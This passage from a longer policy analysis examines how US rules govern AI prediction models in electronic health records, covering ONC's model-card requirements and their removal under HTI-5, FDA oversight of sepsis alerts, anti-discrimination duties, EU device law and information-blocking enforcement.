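"Supplied" can include other companies' models as well as the vendor's own. Epic would be responsible for the card if it included another company's model in its certified product under a contract. It would not be responsible if a hospital bought that model directly and displayed its scores on Epic's screens, even if the model drew all of its data from Epic's records.

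ONC's certification rules bind only companies that seek certification, so ONC had little choice but to leave many models outside the disclosure requirement. In 2025, 68% of hospitals with predictive AI had at least one third-party model and 55% had one that their own staff had developed. Unless the EHR vendor had adopted those models as part of its own product, the hospital had to complete the cards itself or persuade the developer to help. EHR vendors could fairly complain that they had to disclose facts about their models while many direct competitors did not.

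Because the duties applied only to models supplied as part of a product certified for decision support, an EHR vendor could arguably have avoided them by selling a model as a separate, uncertified product. That would have been awkward for a company whose main advantage is that its models come with its health record software.

Hospitals could edit the cards, including those for vendor models. The software had to let a limited set of users, chosen by the hospital, change any entry and add new kinds of information. A hospital could record its own test results, its alert threshold and the name of the person in charge of the model. This was one of the most useful parts of HTI-1 because it let a hospital keep the vendor's claims and its own findings in one place. Vendors were not responsible for the accuracy of users' changes, so an auditor reading a card would have needed to know who wrote each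 entry.

### Risk management

HTI-1 also required vendors to manage the risks of the predictive models they supplied. A vendor had to analyze possible harms related to eight characteristics: validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. It then had to take steps to reduce the risks it found, and to set policies for running this process and for acquiring, managing and using data.

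A vendor analyzing the robustness of a sepsis model might check what happens to the score when a laboratory result arrives two hours late. It might then have the software withhold the score until the result is in. ONC did not define how large a risk was acceptable or which precautions were enough. Two vendors could find the same weakness, and one could redesign the model while the other added a warning to the card.

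Vendors had to publish a summary of how they managed risk, and HIMSS notes that it had to be available through a public link. Outside auditors and researchers could read about a vendor's general approach without a hospital's help. The cards were for users of the software, so a researcher with no connection to a customer had no right to see what a vendor had disclosed about a particular model.

Under HTI-1, model cards had to describe how and how often someone checked a model's accuracy over time, but for certification the vendor only had to declare that it met the criterion. Pennic may therefore overstate what HTI-1 achieved when he describes HTI-5 as freeing vendors from federal audits of how they monitor "model drift," a gradual loss of accuracy as patients and practices change.

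### Would a model card have exposed version 1's faults?

If HTI-1 had applied when hospitals began using Epic's first sepsis model, Epic could have completed all 31 entries without mentioning that the model relied on antibiotic orders or that it used billing records to decide which training patients had sepsis. These were two of the model's main faults.

The regulation required vendors to disclose only nine kinds of model input, which matter for judging fairness and include race, language, sex, date of birth and social circumstances. Orders for drugs and laboratory tests were not among them, although a hospital would need to know that a model used such orders to suspect that it was following doctors' decisions. Vendors also had to describe the model's output, which Epic could have done by calling it a risk score for sepsis. The regulation did not separately require them to disclose how the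 developer had defined the disease in the training data. A vendor might have listed these points under known limitations, but only if it recognized them as limitations.

The card would have shown Epic's reported AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Customers could already find accuracy figures on Epic's UserWeb site. The Michigan researchers later measured an AUROC of 0.63.

The most useful entry would probably have been the name of whoever had tested the model on outside data. Before 2021, the entry could have listed Epic or a customer working with Epic, but no independent team had published a test. A careful hospital might have responded by running its own test before switching on the alerts, but a less careful one, or one without an analyst, could have read the same card and switched them on without testing.

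Certification could be of some use in showing hospitals what they do not know about their machine learning models. Some hospitals do not know who developed theirs, and the first entry on the card is the developer's name and contact details. But certification could not establish whether a model was good enough to use. A model that did no better than guessing could have met the criterion if its vendor had described it honestly and managed its risks.

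### From 34 cuts to 14

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would have cut 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revised seven, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It would also have ended the requirements for model cards and risk management, but kept the basic requirement that certified software support decision tools (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation*).

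The final rule came out on October 26, 2026, and was much narrower. ONC removed 14 criteria, revised seven and kept 39 unchanged. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reported that ONC had "significantly scaled back" its plans. ONC also postponed decisions on information blocking, which is covered by separate data-sharing rules, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026).

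Privacy and security account for much of the difference between the two versions. ONC had planned to drop all 13 criteria on those subjects but kept them after most commenters objected, according to the investment newsletter *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026). Not long before, ONC had added privacy and security requirements for decision support in a separate rule, calling their absence from HTI-1 "an oversight," according to *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* (Healthcare IT News).

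Pennic reports that ONC removed the AI requirements, deleting the paragraphs on source attributes, on users' ability to access and change them, and on risk management. It also ended vendors' duty to keep the information up to date. These changes take effect on December 28, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). By then, the cards will have been mandatory for just under two years. The Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the same effective date for HTI-5 as a whole, except for a few provisions that take effect on January 1, 2027.

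### ONC's reasons

Nonalgorithmic lists three of ONC's reasons for ending the requirement: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. In the proposal, ONC had also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith.

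HTI-1 required vendors to make the cards available only to a limited set of users, and ONC explains that each hospital could decide who they were. Gayed writes that vendors had to build "a clinician-facing screen," but a hospital could have given access only to the committee that approves AI tools. Low use at the bedside is therefore a weak reason to end the requirement. Few clinicians probably opened the cards, since a nurse who gets a sepsis alert at 3 a.m. needs to look at the patient, not read about the demographics of the training data. It would be more useful to know how many committees used the cards and whether the cards changed their decisions.

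The savings are hard to assess because ONC's published total covers the whole rule. It estimates savings of $108.1 million a year from 2027 onward. At a discount rate of 7%, the present value of that amount every year forever is:

$108.1 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion

This closely matches the $1.55 billion that ONC announced, but that figure combines the effects of removing 14 criteria and revising seven, so it doesn't show how much the cards cost. Vendors did have to collect the information, write it in plain language and revise it as their models changed, which is substantial work for a company with a hundred or more AI features. But a vendor that tests its models properly would already have much of the information, and other vendors could often have marked it as unavailable.

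ONC also said that the requirements affected a fairly limited group of developers and that it had not seen benefits large enough to justify the cost, Gayed reports. The number of developers affected is a poor reason to remove the requirements. Epic, Oracle Health and Meditech together supply about 80% of US acute care hospitals, so a rule that binds only a few companies can still inform most hospitals. The argument about costs and benefits is stronger. Vendors had been required to provide the cards for less than a year when ONC proposed ending the requirement, which was probably too short to show benefits, but its supporters still needed evidence that the cards had led hospitals to reject or fix bad models.

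The argument about other regulators depends on how much they cover. A rule against discrimination can address a model that works worse for Black patients than for White patients, but it does little about one that misses two-thirds of sepsis cases in every group. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision support tools in electronic health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so for those tools the rule against discrimination is the only federal safeguard left.

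In the final rule, ONC also argues that easier certification will bring more competitors into the market and give hospitals more choice. Cheaper compliance does help a new company, particularly one with few staff. But a new EHR company that supplied no predictive models had no model cards to write under HTI-1. It would still have to persuade hospitals to replace their record systems, and model cards barely affect the cost of replacing them. Ending the cards could even weaken competition between models, because hospitals would find it harder to compare their EHR vendor's sepsis model with a third party's.

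The EHR Association (2026), the vendors' trade group, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. The group was still studying the rule when it issued the statement, which does not mention the model cards.

### Hospital committees and bargaining power

A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. That majority may overstate the opposition, because organizations that would lose something usually have more reason to comment than those that would gain a little. Still, some commenters identified a serious flaw in ONC's case. They argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy AI tools, approve them and monitor their safety.

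ONC once held a similar view. When it issued HTI-1, it said the attributes would also serve organizations "during procurement, implementation, and analysis," according to a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy. A committee could read the card before approving a model and later compare the vendor's claims with the hospital's results. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement.

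ONC's decision to keep the privacy criteria makes its decision on the cards harder to defend. Hospitals had warned that without those criteria they would have to verify security features themselves, and that vendors might drop some features to save money. Gayed reports that small and rural hospitals were the most worried because they had the least power to get the features written into a contract. They have just as little power to demand a model's training and test data.

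Gayed defends the distinction by arguing that hospitals can't easily verify security, while the way a vendor explains its AI is a design choice that the market can settle. This is partly right, because a hospital can test a model's accuracy on its own patients. But those tests don't show which patients the vendor excluded from training or whether the model failed elsewhere, which a hospital can learn only from the vendor or another customer. Gayed's newsletter also recommends Oracle's stock as a way to profit from the rule, which is a reason to treat its praise of the rule with some caution.

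A better argument for treating the two differently is that every hospital needs secure records, while a model card helps only if someone at the hospital reads it and knows what to do about a poor answer. A security failure can also expose millions of patients' data at once. Hospitals with the least bargaining power often have the fewest people to review model cards. A required test by an outside laboratory would have helped them more than a card, but HTI-1 never required one.

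### After December 28

Vendors can still publish model cards under HTI-5. They have already written cards for their existing models, and large customers may insist on keeping them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to make disclosure of the 31 attributes a term of their purchase contracts and to require a new disclosure with every update. Saving copies of the current cards before the requirement ends would also let a hospital compare them with later versions.

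New models are the larger concern. Epic plans to release Curiosity in March 2027, about three months after vendors' duty to provide model cards ends. Curiosity would probably have counted as a predictive intervention under HTI-1, but it would have been hard to describe on a card because it has many uses and its accuracy varies so much from one prediction to another. Epic has published more about Curiosity's training and performance than it did about its first sepsis model, though no certification rule required it to. Its papers on Curiosity cover much of what a card would, but Epic can choose what to publish about the next version.

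Hospitals may also lose the standard place to record what they know about other models. If ONC has deleted the whole paragraph on access and changes, as Pennic reports, certified software will no longer need fields for a hospital's own entries. The hospital could keep the same information in a spreadsheet, but staff would have to remember that it exists. But the deletions do not appear to include the requirement to let customers switch on models from other developers. That requirement gives third parties a basic right to have their models run in certified software, although ONC has never specified how well this has to work.

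Other changes to certification reduce the testing of the software itself. Vendors no longer have to submit annual plans for testing certified functions in real use, and their reports on results will cover only certain data connections, according to Gayed. They can also declare that they followed a safety-focused design process instead of testing the finished software with users, as was previously required. Neither kind of testing measured a model's accuracy, but testing with users could reveal, for example, that nurses misread an alert.

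Hospitals will have to rely more on their own records of how models perform. Nonalgorithmic recommends recording which alerts staff override and how long each review takes, and gives an example from a Medicare pilot that uses AI to review requests for treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised the total to 84%, so reviewers overturned more than half of the AI's decisions not to approve. A model card written before launch could not have included that figure. HTI-1 required certified software to let users record and export feedback on guideline-based alerts, including how they responded, but did not extend that requirement to predictive models.

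## Does medical device law cover AI in health records?

The FDA regards software that alerts clinicians to sepsis as a medical device, whoever makes it. A company normally needs the agency's permission to sell such a device. Epic and Oracle Health appear to have supplied sepsis alerts for years without that permission. Two smaller companies, Prenosis and Bayesian Health, tested their products and went through FDA review. In the European Union, an outside body would have to assess a vendor's sepsis model before the vendor could sell it.

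### Four conditions for an exemption

US law treats a product, including software, as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives FDA's interpretation of them. The table applies the conditions to a sepsis alert that uses health record data and whose workings the clinician can't review.

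| To be exempt, the software must | Does the sepsis alert qualify? |
|---|---|
| Not analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or monitor | Probably, if it uses separate readings such as the latest blood pressure |
| Display or analyze medical information | Yes |
| Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | No, because the FDA considers the alert a specific diagnostic output |
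| Let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations | No, because the clinician can't see the reasoning and has little time to check it |

Software is exempt only if it meets all four conditions, so the alert is not exempt. The FDA's examples of devices include almost this exact case: software that analyzes a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis," and alerts a professional.

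The rule on signals and patterns is harder to apply. The FDA says that routine vital signs taken at separate encounters generally do not form a pattern. But it also says that software analyzes a pattern if it checks hourly pulse and oxygen readings for deterioration, even when the readings come from the health record. A model that uses only the latest reading is closer to the first case, and one that follows hourly trends is closer to the second. The distinction hardly matters for a sepsis alert, which fails other conditions for exemption, but it could decide whether a less urgent model is exempt.

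A model with a secret formula can still qualify for an exemption. The FDA recommends that the maker identify the model's inputs, describe in plain language how it was developed and tested, and show the clinician relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. The model cards that ONC is ending contain some of this information.

Epic could argue that version 1 of its sepsis model met this condition, since Epic said hospital administrators could see the full formula and inputs. But the law refers to the professional who receives the recommendation, and a formula shown to administrators is little help to a nurse answering an alert. Version 2 would be harder to explain because it combines many decision trees.

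Under the FDA's interpretation, even a good explanation would not exempt a sepsis alert, because the agency thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. It also worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure.

Removing the alert and just displaying the score probably wouldn't be enough either. The FDA says it will continue to oversee software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, an example that doesn't involve an alarm. A sepsis score that warns of danger within hours is just as urgent.

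### What changed in January 2026

In its first final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the FDA said that software giving a risk score for a specific disease could not be exempt because it provided a specific output rather than supporting a recommendation. This position was new and could reduce the range of exempt software, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022).

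Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, said the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency issued revised guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
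|---|---|---|
| Risk score for a specific disease | Expressly not exempt | The FDA dropped this statement, but a specific output still isn't exempt |
| Software that gives a single recommendation | Not exempt | Not exempt, but the FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Urgent decisions | Fail the conditions on recommendations and independent review | Fail the condition on independent review |
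| Explaining the algorithm | Summarize its logic or methods | Summarize the general approach, in detail suited to the user |
| Sepsis alert | Device | Device |

*Source: the two FDA guidance documents.*

The revision therefore left sepsis alerts under FDA oversight. Faruq and Deoras (2026) again gave the sepsis alert as an example of a device in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA slides for a public event in March. According to them, the agency had stopped considering urgency when deciding whether software supports a recommendation, but still considered it when deciding whether a clinician can review the basis for the recommendation.

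The revision matters more for longer-term predictions. The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test. Such software still counts as a device, but its maker can sell it without FDA review. The same applies to software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The agency will still oversee software that predicts death in the hospital from near-real-time measurements in order to guide immediate care.

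A single Curiosity model from Epic could have both regulated and unregulated uses, because the FDA looks at each function of a product separately. A forecast of a new diagnosis within two years resembles the cardiovascular example, while a forecast that prompts staff to move a patient to intensive care that night would probably be a device. Epic would still have to explain the basis of the longer-term forecasts to clinicians, which may be difficult because the model makes its estimates by simulating a patient's future many times.

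Chart summaries are more likely to be exempt. The FDA lists patient data reports and summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that can qualify for exemption. But it does not discuss generative AI in its examples, and an AI summary that suggested a diagnosis would raise the same questions as a predictive model.

The FDA's guidance is not binding, and the four conditions in the Cures Act do not mention urgency. A vendor whose alert shows clinicians the reasons for a score could therefore argue in court that the alert is exempt. The FDA could reply that clinicians can't independently review reasons they have no time to read. If a model shows no reasons, the FDA has the better argument, because the model fails the independent-review condition even if urgency doesn't count.

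### Sepsis models without FDA clearance

Neither Epic nor Cerner, now Oracle Health, had FDA clearance for its sepsis tool when the agency issued its 2022 guidance, MedTech Dive reported. Neither company appears to have obtained clearance for any prediction model since.

By late 2024, the FDA had cleared two scores that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate, the Rothman Index and eCART. Epic's deterioration index has a similar purpose and closely resembles the FDA's example of software that looks for signs of deterioration and alerts a professional, so it is probably a medical device too.

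The FDA has put little visible pressure on hospitals or vendors to act. As of early 2024, no public record showed the agency taking enforcement action against a hospital for using an uncleared sepsis tool, or a hospital turning one off because of the guidance. *Bridging the gap*, a viewpoint article in The Lancet Digital Health, argues that unclear rules and light enforcement keep existing practice in place, even though health systems know the FDA's authority covers some of their software.

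The FDA has a practical reason to hold back. Hundreds of hospitals use Epic's sepsis models, and an order to stop could leave them without any automated sepsis warning while they looked for a replacement. The agency could instead give vendors a deadline to apply for clearance. Until it takes a step like this, its view that sepsis alerts are devices will have little effect on the ones most hospitals use.

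### What Prenosis and Bayesian Health had to show

The FDA (2024) authorized the first AI sepsis tool, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024. Because no similar device was legally on the market, Prenosis used the De Novo process, in which the agency creates a new category of device and sets its rules. Two years later, the FDA (2026) cleared Bayesian Health's Sepsis Flagging Device through the more common 510(k) process, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case ImmunoScore.

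| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device |
|---|---|---|
| Time under review | 11 months | Nearly 14 months |
| Intended patients | Adults already suspected of having sepsis, with a blood culture ordered | All adults in emergency or acute hospital care |
| Output | One score and risk category per order | Flags throughout the stay |
| Main test | 746 patients at three sites | 7,732 encounters at four hospitals |
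| Main result | AUROC of 0.81 or 0.84, depending on how physicians' judgments were combined | Sensitivity of 79.4% and specificity of 89.5% |

*Sources: FDA; Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a copy of the agency's decision summary; and FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.*

Any company that seeks clearance for a sepsis model must follow the rules for this category. It must test the model on representative patients whose data it did not use in training, justify how it determined who had sepsis, and report results by hospital and demographic group. It must also test what happens when inputs are missing and whether clinicians can use the product safely. The FDA requires the company to keep checking the model's performance after launch and to have a procedure for telling users the results.

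These duties go well beyond ONC's model cards. A vendor could mark external validation as unavailable on a model card, but a sepsis model can't get FDA clearance without a clinical test.

The FDA has applied the standard with some flexibility. Bayesian aimed for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Its product met that goal for specificity but not for sensitivity, where the interval ran from 74.2% to 84.6%. The FDA cleared the product anyway, citing its overall performance.

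Most of Bayesian's flags were also false alarms. Only 221 of 1,895 (11.7%) came within the 24-hour period around the start of sepsis in a patient who had it. The software flagged 185 of the 233 encounters with sepsis and 784 of the 7,499 without it, so about 19% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. Nurses therefore still get false alarms from FDA-cleared software, and these are hard to avoid when only 3% of patients have sepsis.

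The public summary also doesn't show whether the flags came early enough to help. Physicians reviewed records to decide when sepsis began, which is a strength, but a flag could count as correct even if it came after that time. The model's inputs include medications, procedures and consult orders, so it could have the same label leakage as version 1 of Epic's model. The summary does not report how Bayesian's product performed before clinicians first suspected sepsis.

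Neither company's summary shows that its product saves lives, which is common for AI devices. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, reports that the FDA had authorized more than 1,450 of these devices by the end of 2025 and that randomized trials supported fewer than 2% of the cleared devices.

In some respects, version 2 of Epic's sepsis model has more published evidence than the maker of either of these products had to supply. The four-system study alone covered about 29 times as many encounters as Bayesian's test. But hospital researchers chose to do that study, and it came out more than three years after Epic released the model. FDA review requires a company to produce evidence before its product goes on sale.

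### A heavier burden for third parties?

A company that seeks clearance has to pay for a clinical study and wait for a decision, which took nearly 14 months for Bayesian. Once cleared, it must run a quality management system, report injuries linked to the device, and get new clearance for some changes. An EHR vendor that treats its sepsis model as exempt avoids these requirements and can turn the model on for existing customers while a competitor waits for the FDA.

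The difference in regulation is even larger for updates. ImmunoScore uses a locked algorithm, meaning that it doesn't change with new data, while hospitals can retrain version 2 of Epic's model on their own patients. A company with a cleared device can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance, but it has to describe and justify those changes, whereas Epic can revise its model without the FDA's permission.

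The counter-argument is that the exemption's four conditions depend on what software does and do not favor EHR vendors. A third party's two-year risk forecast gets the same treatment as Epic's, and the FDA considers both Epic's and Bayesian's sepsis alerts to be devices. Some third parties also sell without review. Prenosis chose to seek it, and its chief executive, Bobby Reddy Jr., told MedTech Dive that the company made that decision before the FDA set out the requirement.

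This argument is right about the law, but the FDA's light enforcement helps established vendors more than start-ups. A hospital may accept an uncleared model from the company that already runs its records, while its lawyers may ask a start-up for proof of FDA clearance. It is unclear how often this happens. Two reviewed sepsis products are also too few to show that the cost of review keeps competitors out.

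Clearance also gives a company an independent review to show hospitals and may help it get paid. Medical Device Network reported that Bayesian had applied for a temporary Medicare payment for new technology, which would begin in October 2026. An EHR vendor that includes its model in a standard contract has less need for a separate payment.

Stricter enforcement would treat vendors and third parties more equally, but the burden could still be heavier for start-ups. Epic could spread the cost of a clinical study over hundreds of customers, while a start-up might have only a few. Even so, enforcing the rules against everyone would be fairer than the present system, in which the companies that volunteer for review bear most of its cost.

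### The hospital's duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, including nearly all hospitals. A 2024 federal rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools," from AI models to paper flowcharts. The rule therefore covers a sepsis model whether or not the FDA considers the model a device.

Since May 1, 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The rule does not require an outside test or set a minimum accuracy.

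It binds the hospital, and it binds the vendor only if the vendor itself receives federal health funding. If a hospital finds that its sepsis model misses far more cases in young adults than in older ones, as version 2 did at Tufts, it can change the alert threshold, add another check for younger patients or stop using the model, but it can't make the vendor redesign the model.

The rule's duties on decision tools remain in force, although a federal court in Mississippi struck down its provisions on gender identity in October 2025. ONC cited the rule as a reason to end model cards, but the cards had to state whether a model used race, sex or age, which a hospital needs to know to comply.

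### How European rules differ

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has no equivalent of the Cures Act exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, predict or treat disease in individual patients. Under EU guidance, one part of a record system can be a device even if the rest is not, so a vendor could not avoid the rules by building its sepsis model into the record.

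Software that informs diagnosis or treatment belongs at least to class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk classes. A sepsis model could belong to a higher class because a wrong decision might cause serious harm or death. From class IIa upward, a notified body must review the maker's evidence and quality system. Notified bodies are independent organizations that national authorities approve to assess devices. They usually examine the maker's tests and do not run their own.

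The AI Act adds duties for medical AI that needs this kind of assessment, including checks on training data, human oversight and accuracy. The European Health Data Space regulation covers the record systems themselves, mainly their ability to exchange data and log who has used it.

| EU law | Outside assessment of a vendor's sepsis model? | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Yes, by a notified body | Since May 2021, with extra time until the end of 2028 for some older software |
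| AI Act | Yes, as part of the device assessment | The 2024 act set August 2027 for AI in medical devices; the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to move this to August 2028 |
| European Health Data Space | No; vendors declare that their record systems comply | From March 2029 for the first types of data |

The device rules are therefore the ones that already require outside review of a vendor's sepsis model. They are less strict for hospitals that build their own, which can use such a model without a notified body's review if they meet certain conditions, including showing that no suitable product is on the market. In Europe, a vendor thus faces a heavier burden than a hospital that builds its own model, and the same burden as a third party.

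European review does not necessarily give outside researchers more information than FDA review does. Makers have to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class. If a sepsis model were in a lower class, a notified body could examine its error rates without the public seeing them. In the United States, anyone can read in the FDA's summary that Bayesian's product missed its sensitivity target.

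## Can data-sharing rules and antitrust law open vendors' platforms?

US data-sharing law can probably help a hospital connect another company's sepsis model to its patient records. It helps an outside auditor much less, because it covers patients' health information and not the models. Regulators don't appear to have fined or banned any large EHR vendor under this law. Epic faces antitrust lawsuits and a federal inquiry, but these mostly concern competitors' access to data, and none appears to have ended in a finding that Epic broke the law.

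### What counts as information blocking

The Cures Act bans information blocking. ONC's *Enforcement Alert* defines this as a practice that is likely to stop, hinder or seriously discourage people from getting, sharing or using electronic health information, unless another law requires the practice or an exception covers it. An investigator therefore doesn't have to show that anyone actually lost access.

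The ban binds health care providers, developers of certified health software, and the networks that pass records between organizations. It applies to a developer's conduct in general, not just to its certified products, so Epic could not avoid it by leaving an AI tool uncertified. A start-up that sells only an uncertified sepsis model usually falls outside the ban, but it can still file a complaint against Epic.

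Vendors face a stricter standard of knowledge than hospitals, as McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS announces information blocking enforcement “crackdown”* explains. A vendor breaks the law if it knows, or should know, that a practice is likely to interfere with access, while a hospital must know that the practice is both unreasonable and likely to interfere with access. If a vendor takes six months to answer every request from a competitor, it can't defend itself by saying that nobody realized the delay would matter. A hospital that caused the same delay could probably defend itself by saying it honestly believed its security checks needed the time.

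ONC's regulations contain about ten exceptions. These six matter most to AI companies and auditors:

| Exception | What it lets a vendor do |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Refuse if a legal condition for sharing is missing, such as a patient's authorization |
| Security | Limit access to deal with a specific security risk, if it treats everyone alike |
| Infeasibility | Refuse a request it can't reasonably meet, if it explains why in writing within 10 business days |
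| Manner | Supply the data in another way if it lacks the technology to do what the requester asked or the two can't agree on terms |
| Fees | Charge its reasonable costs plus a reasonable profit, using the same criteria for everyone |
| Licensing | Charge a reasonable royalty for technology that the requester needs to reach the data |

A vendor that meets all of an exception's conditions is protected, but one that falls short hasn't necessarily broken the law, because investigators still have to weigh the facts of each case.

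King & Spalding's *Navigating Recent Developments in the Health Information Technology Sector* (2026) reports that, according to ONC, the fees exception does not protect a vendor that takes a share of what another company earns from the data. An EHR vendor could charge a company that sells a sepsis model for the work of connecting it, but would risk a complaint if it demanded 15% of the company's sales.

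### Penalties

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) investigates complaints and can fine a vendor up to $1 million per violation, according to HHS OIG's *Information Blocking*. The office intends to reserve the maximum fine for particularly egregious conduct and treat knowing violations as the most serious, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS-OIG Releases Final Rule Implementing Information Blocking Penalties*.

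The total penalty depends on how the inspector general counts violations. If a vendor refused the same connection at 40 hospitals and each refusal counted separately, the maximum would be $40 million. That would ruin a small software company, but Epic takes in billions of dollars a year.

ONC can also withdraw certification from a vendor's software and ban the vendor from its certification program. This would hurt Epic far more than any likely fine, but ONC may hesitate because it would also hurt Epic's customers. Hospitals that block information don't pay these fines but can lose some of their Medicare payments.

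### The enforcement record

The ban took effect on April 5, 2021, and the inspector general could enforce it against vendors and networks from September 1, 2023. Penalties for hospitals and other providers took effect on July 1, 2024. But *The Wait Is Over* (Pitman, 2026) reports that there had been no enforcement by February 2026.

The government has since become stricter. In September 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. directed HHS to put resources into active enforcement. In February 2026, Thomas Keane, who heads ONC at HHS, announced that the office was sending software developers notices of potential nonconformity. A notice opens a review of whether a developer has broken the conditions of certification, but it is not a finding or a penalty. Pitman does not give the number of notices or name the companies.

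As of early December 2026, no large vendor, including Epic, Oracle Health and Meditech, appears to have been fined or banned for information blocking. More than five years after the rule against it took effect, vendors still have little evidence that breaking the rule would lead to a penalty.

Penalties have been lacking even though ONC received 2,450 claims of possible information blocking between April 2021 and the end of July 2026, according to its *Information Blocking Claims*. The spring edition, *Information Blocking Claims* (2026), counted 1,792, so more than a quarter of all claims arrived in roughly the last four months. News of the crackdown may have encouraged people to complain, or blocking may have become more common. Each claim is only an allegation, and ONC's logging it doesn't mean that anyone has investigated it.

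The spring edition also reports that 1,407 claims (79%) were against health care providers and 293 (16%) were against developers with certified products. These figures may understate the vendors' part in the problem, because a patient who can't get a record will usually blame the hospital, even if its software caused the difficulty.

Patients filed 1,096 of the claims and health software developers only 123. Developers may have few grounds for complaint, or they may fear angering a vendor whose platform they need. The Cures Act gives them some protection by generally barring ONC from revealing information that would identify who made a claim. But if only one sepsis company has asked a vendor for a particular connection, the vendor could easily guess who complained.

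Fewer of the networks that exchange records between hospitals report information blocking. *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) gives ONC's view that fewer companies may now be impeding the flow of data, although some could be doing so frequently. This evidence is about exchanging patient records, so it doesn't show whether AI companies find it easier to connect their products.

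### Scores, weights and test results

The law protects access only to electronic health information. ONC's regulations define this as identifiable patient information in a "designated record set," which includes medical and billing records and any other records a provider uses to make decisions about patients.

A sepsis score that a nurse sees probably meets this definition. A record that a patient scored 37 at 9:15 is information about that patient, and staff use it to decide whether to check on them. The same is true of the patient's blood pressure, laboratory results and later diagnosis of sepsis. A hospital would therefore have a good case against a vendor that refused to release stored scores.

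Scores from a silent test are less clearly part of the designated record set. They also describe identifiable patients, but the vendor could argue that they fall outside the set because the hospital deliberately kept them from influencing care. The hospital would have a stronger reply if the software stored the scores in the medical record.

A model's weights almost certainly fall outside the definition. In version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, the weight given to a fast pulse was the same for every patient, so it revealed nothing about any one of them. Version 2 can be trained on data from a hospital's own patients, but its decision trees still aren't a record of any individual.

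An auditor who wanted the weights would have to rely on the word "use," which ONC's regulations define as the ability to understand health information and act on it. The auditor could argue that nobody can understand a score of 37 without knowing how the model produced it. This argument might oblige a vendor to explain the scale. It probably would not require the vendor to disclose the weights, because a clinician can act on a score without them, just as a doctor can act on a blood test without knowing the design of the laboratory machine.

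The law also doesn't cover a vendor's test results if they are summary figures, such as an AUROC or a count of false alarms. It may cover the individual scores and diagnoses behind those figures. The law can therefore help a hospital repeat a vendor's test on its own patients, but it can't require the vendor to share its report.

### A sepsis company and an auditor

Suppose a hospital that uses Epic's software wants to try a start-up's sepsis model. The start-up needs live data from patients' electronic records and somewhere to show its alerts.

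The start-up has a strong claim to the data if the hospital has approved the connection and signed the necessary privacy agreement, but it may still have to accept limits on how it gets them. If the model checks 400 inpatients every 15 minutes, it will make 38,400 checks a day. Epic could reasonably charge for the extra load or ask the company to spread out its requests, but a flat refusal would be much harder to defend.

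Security concerns may not justify a vendor's delay in connecting an outside app. Crowell & Moring report that, in the inspector general's view, a vendor generally doesn't need to vet an app for security when the app connects through certified technology with certain protections. The inspector general also said that contract terms could amount to information blocking if the parties have unequal bargaining power or if the terms shift liability. A start-up could therefore complain if Epic required it to accept unlimited liability to get the data.

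The alert is more difficult because certified software has to let other programs read a standard set of data but mostly does not have to let them add anything. ONC acknowledged this gap in its October 2026 rule, saying it wanted future requirements to "move beyond read-only interactions."

The information-blocking rules go further in principle, because acting on health information can include writing to the record. But under one condition of the infeasibility exception, a vendor may refuse an outside company that wants to modify patients' data. Epic could use this condition to refuse a start-up that asked to store its scores in Epic's record. The condition doesn't apply when a provider makes the request to a vendor that handles data on its behalf, so a hospital that wants the scores in the record should make the request itself.

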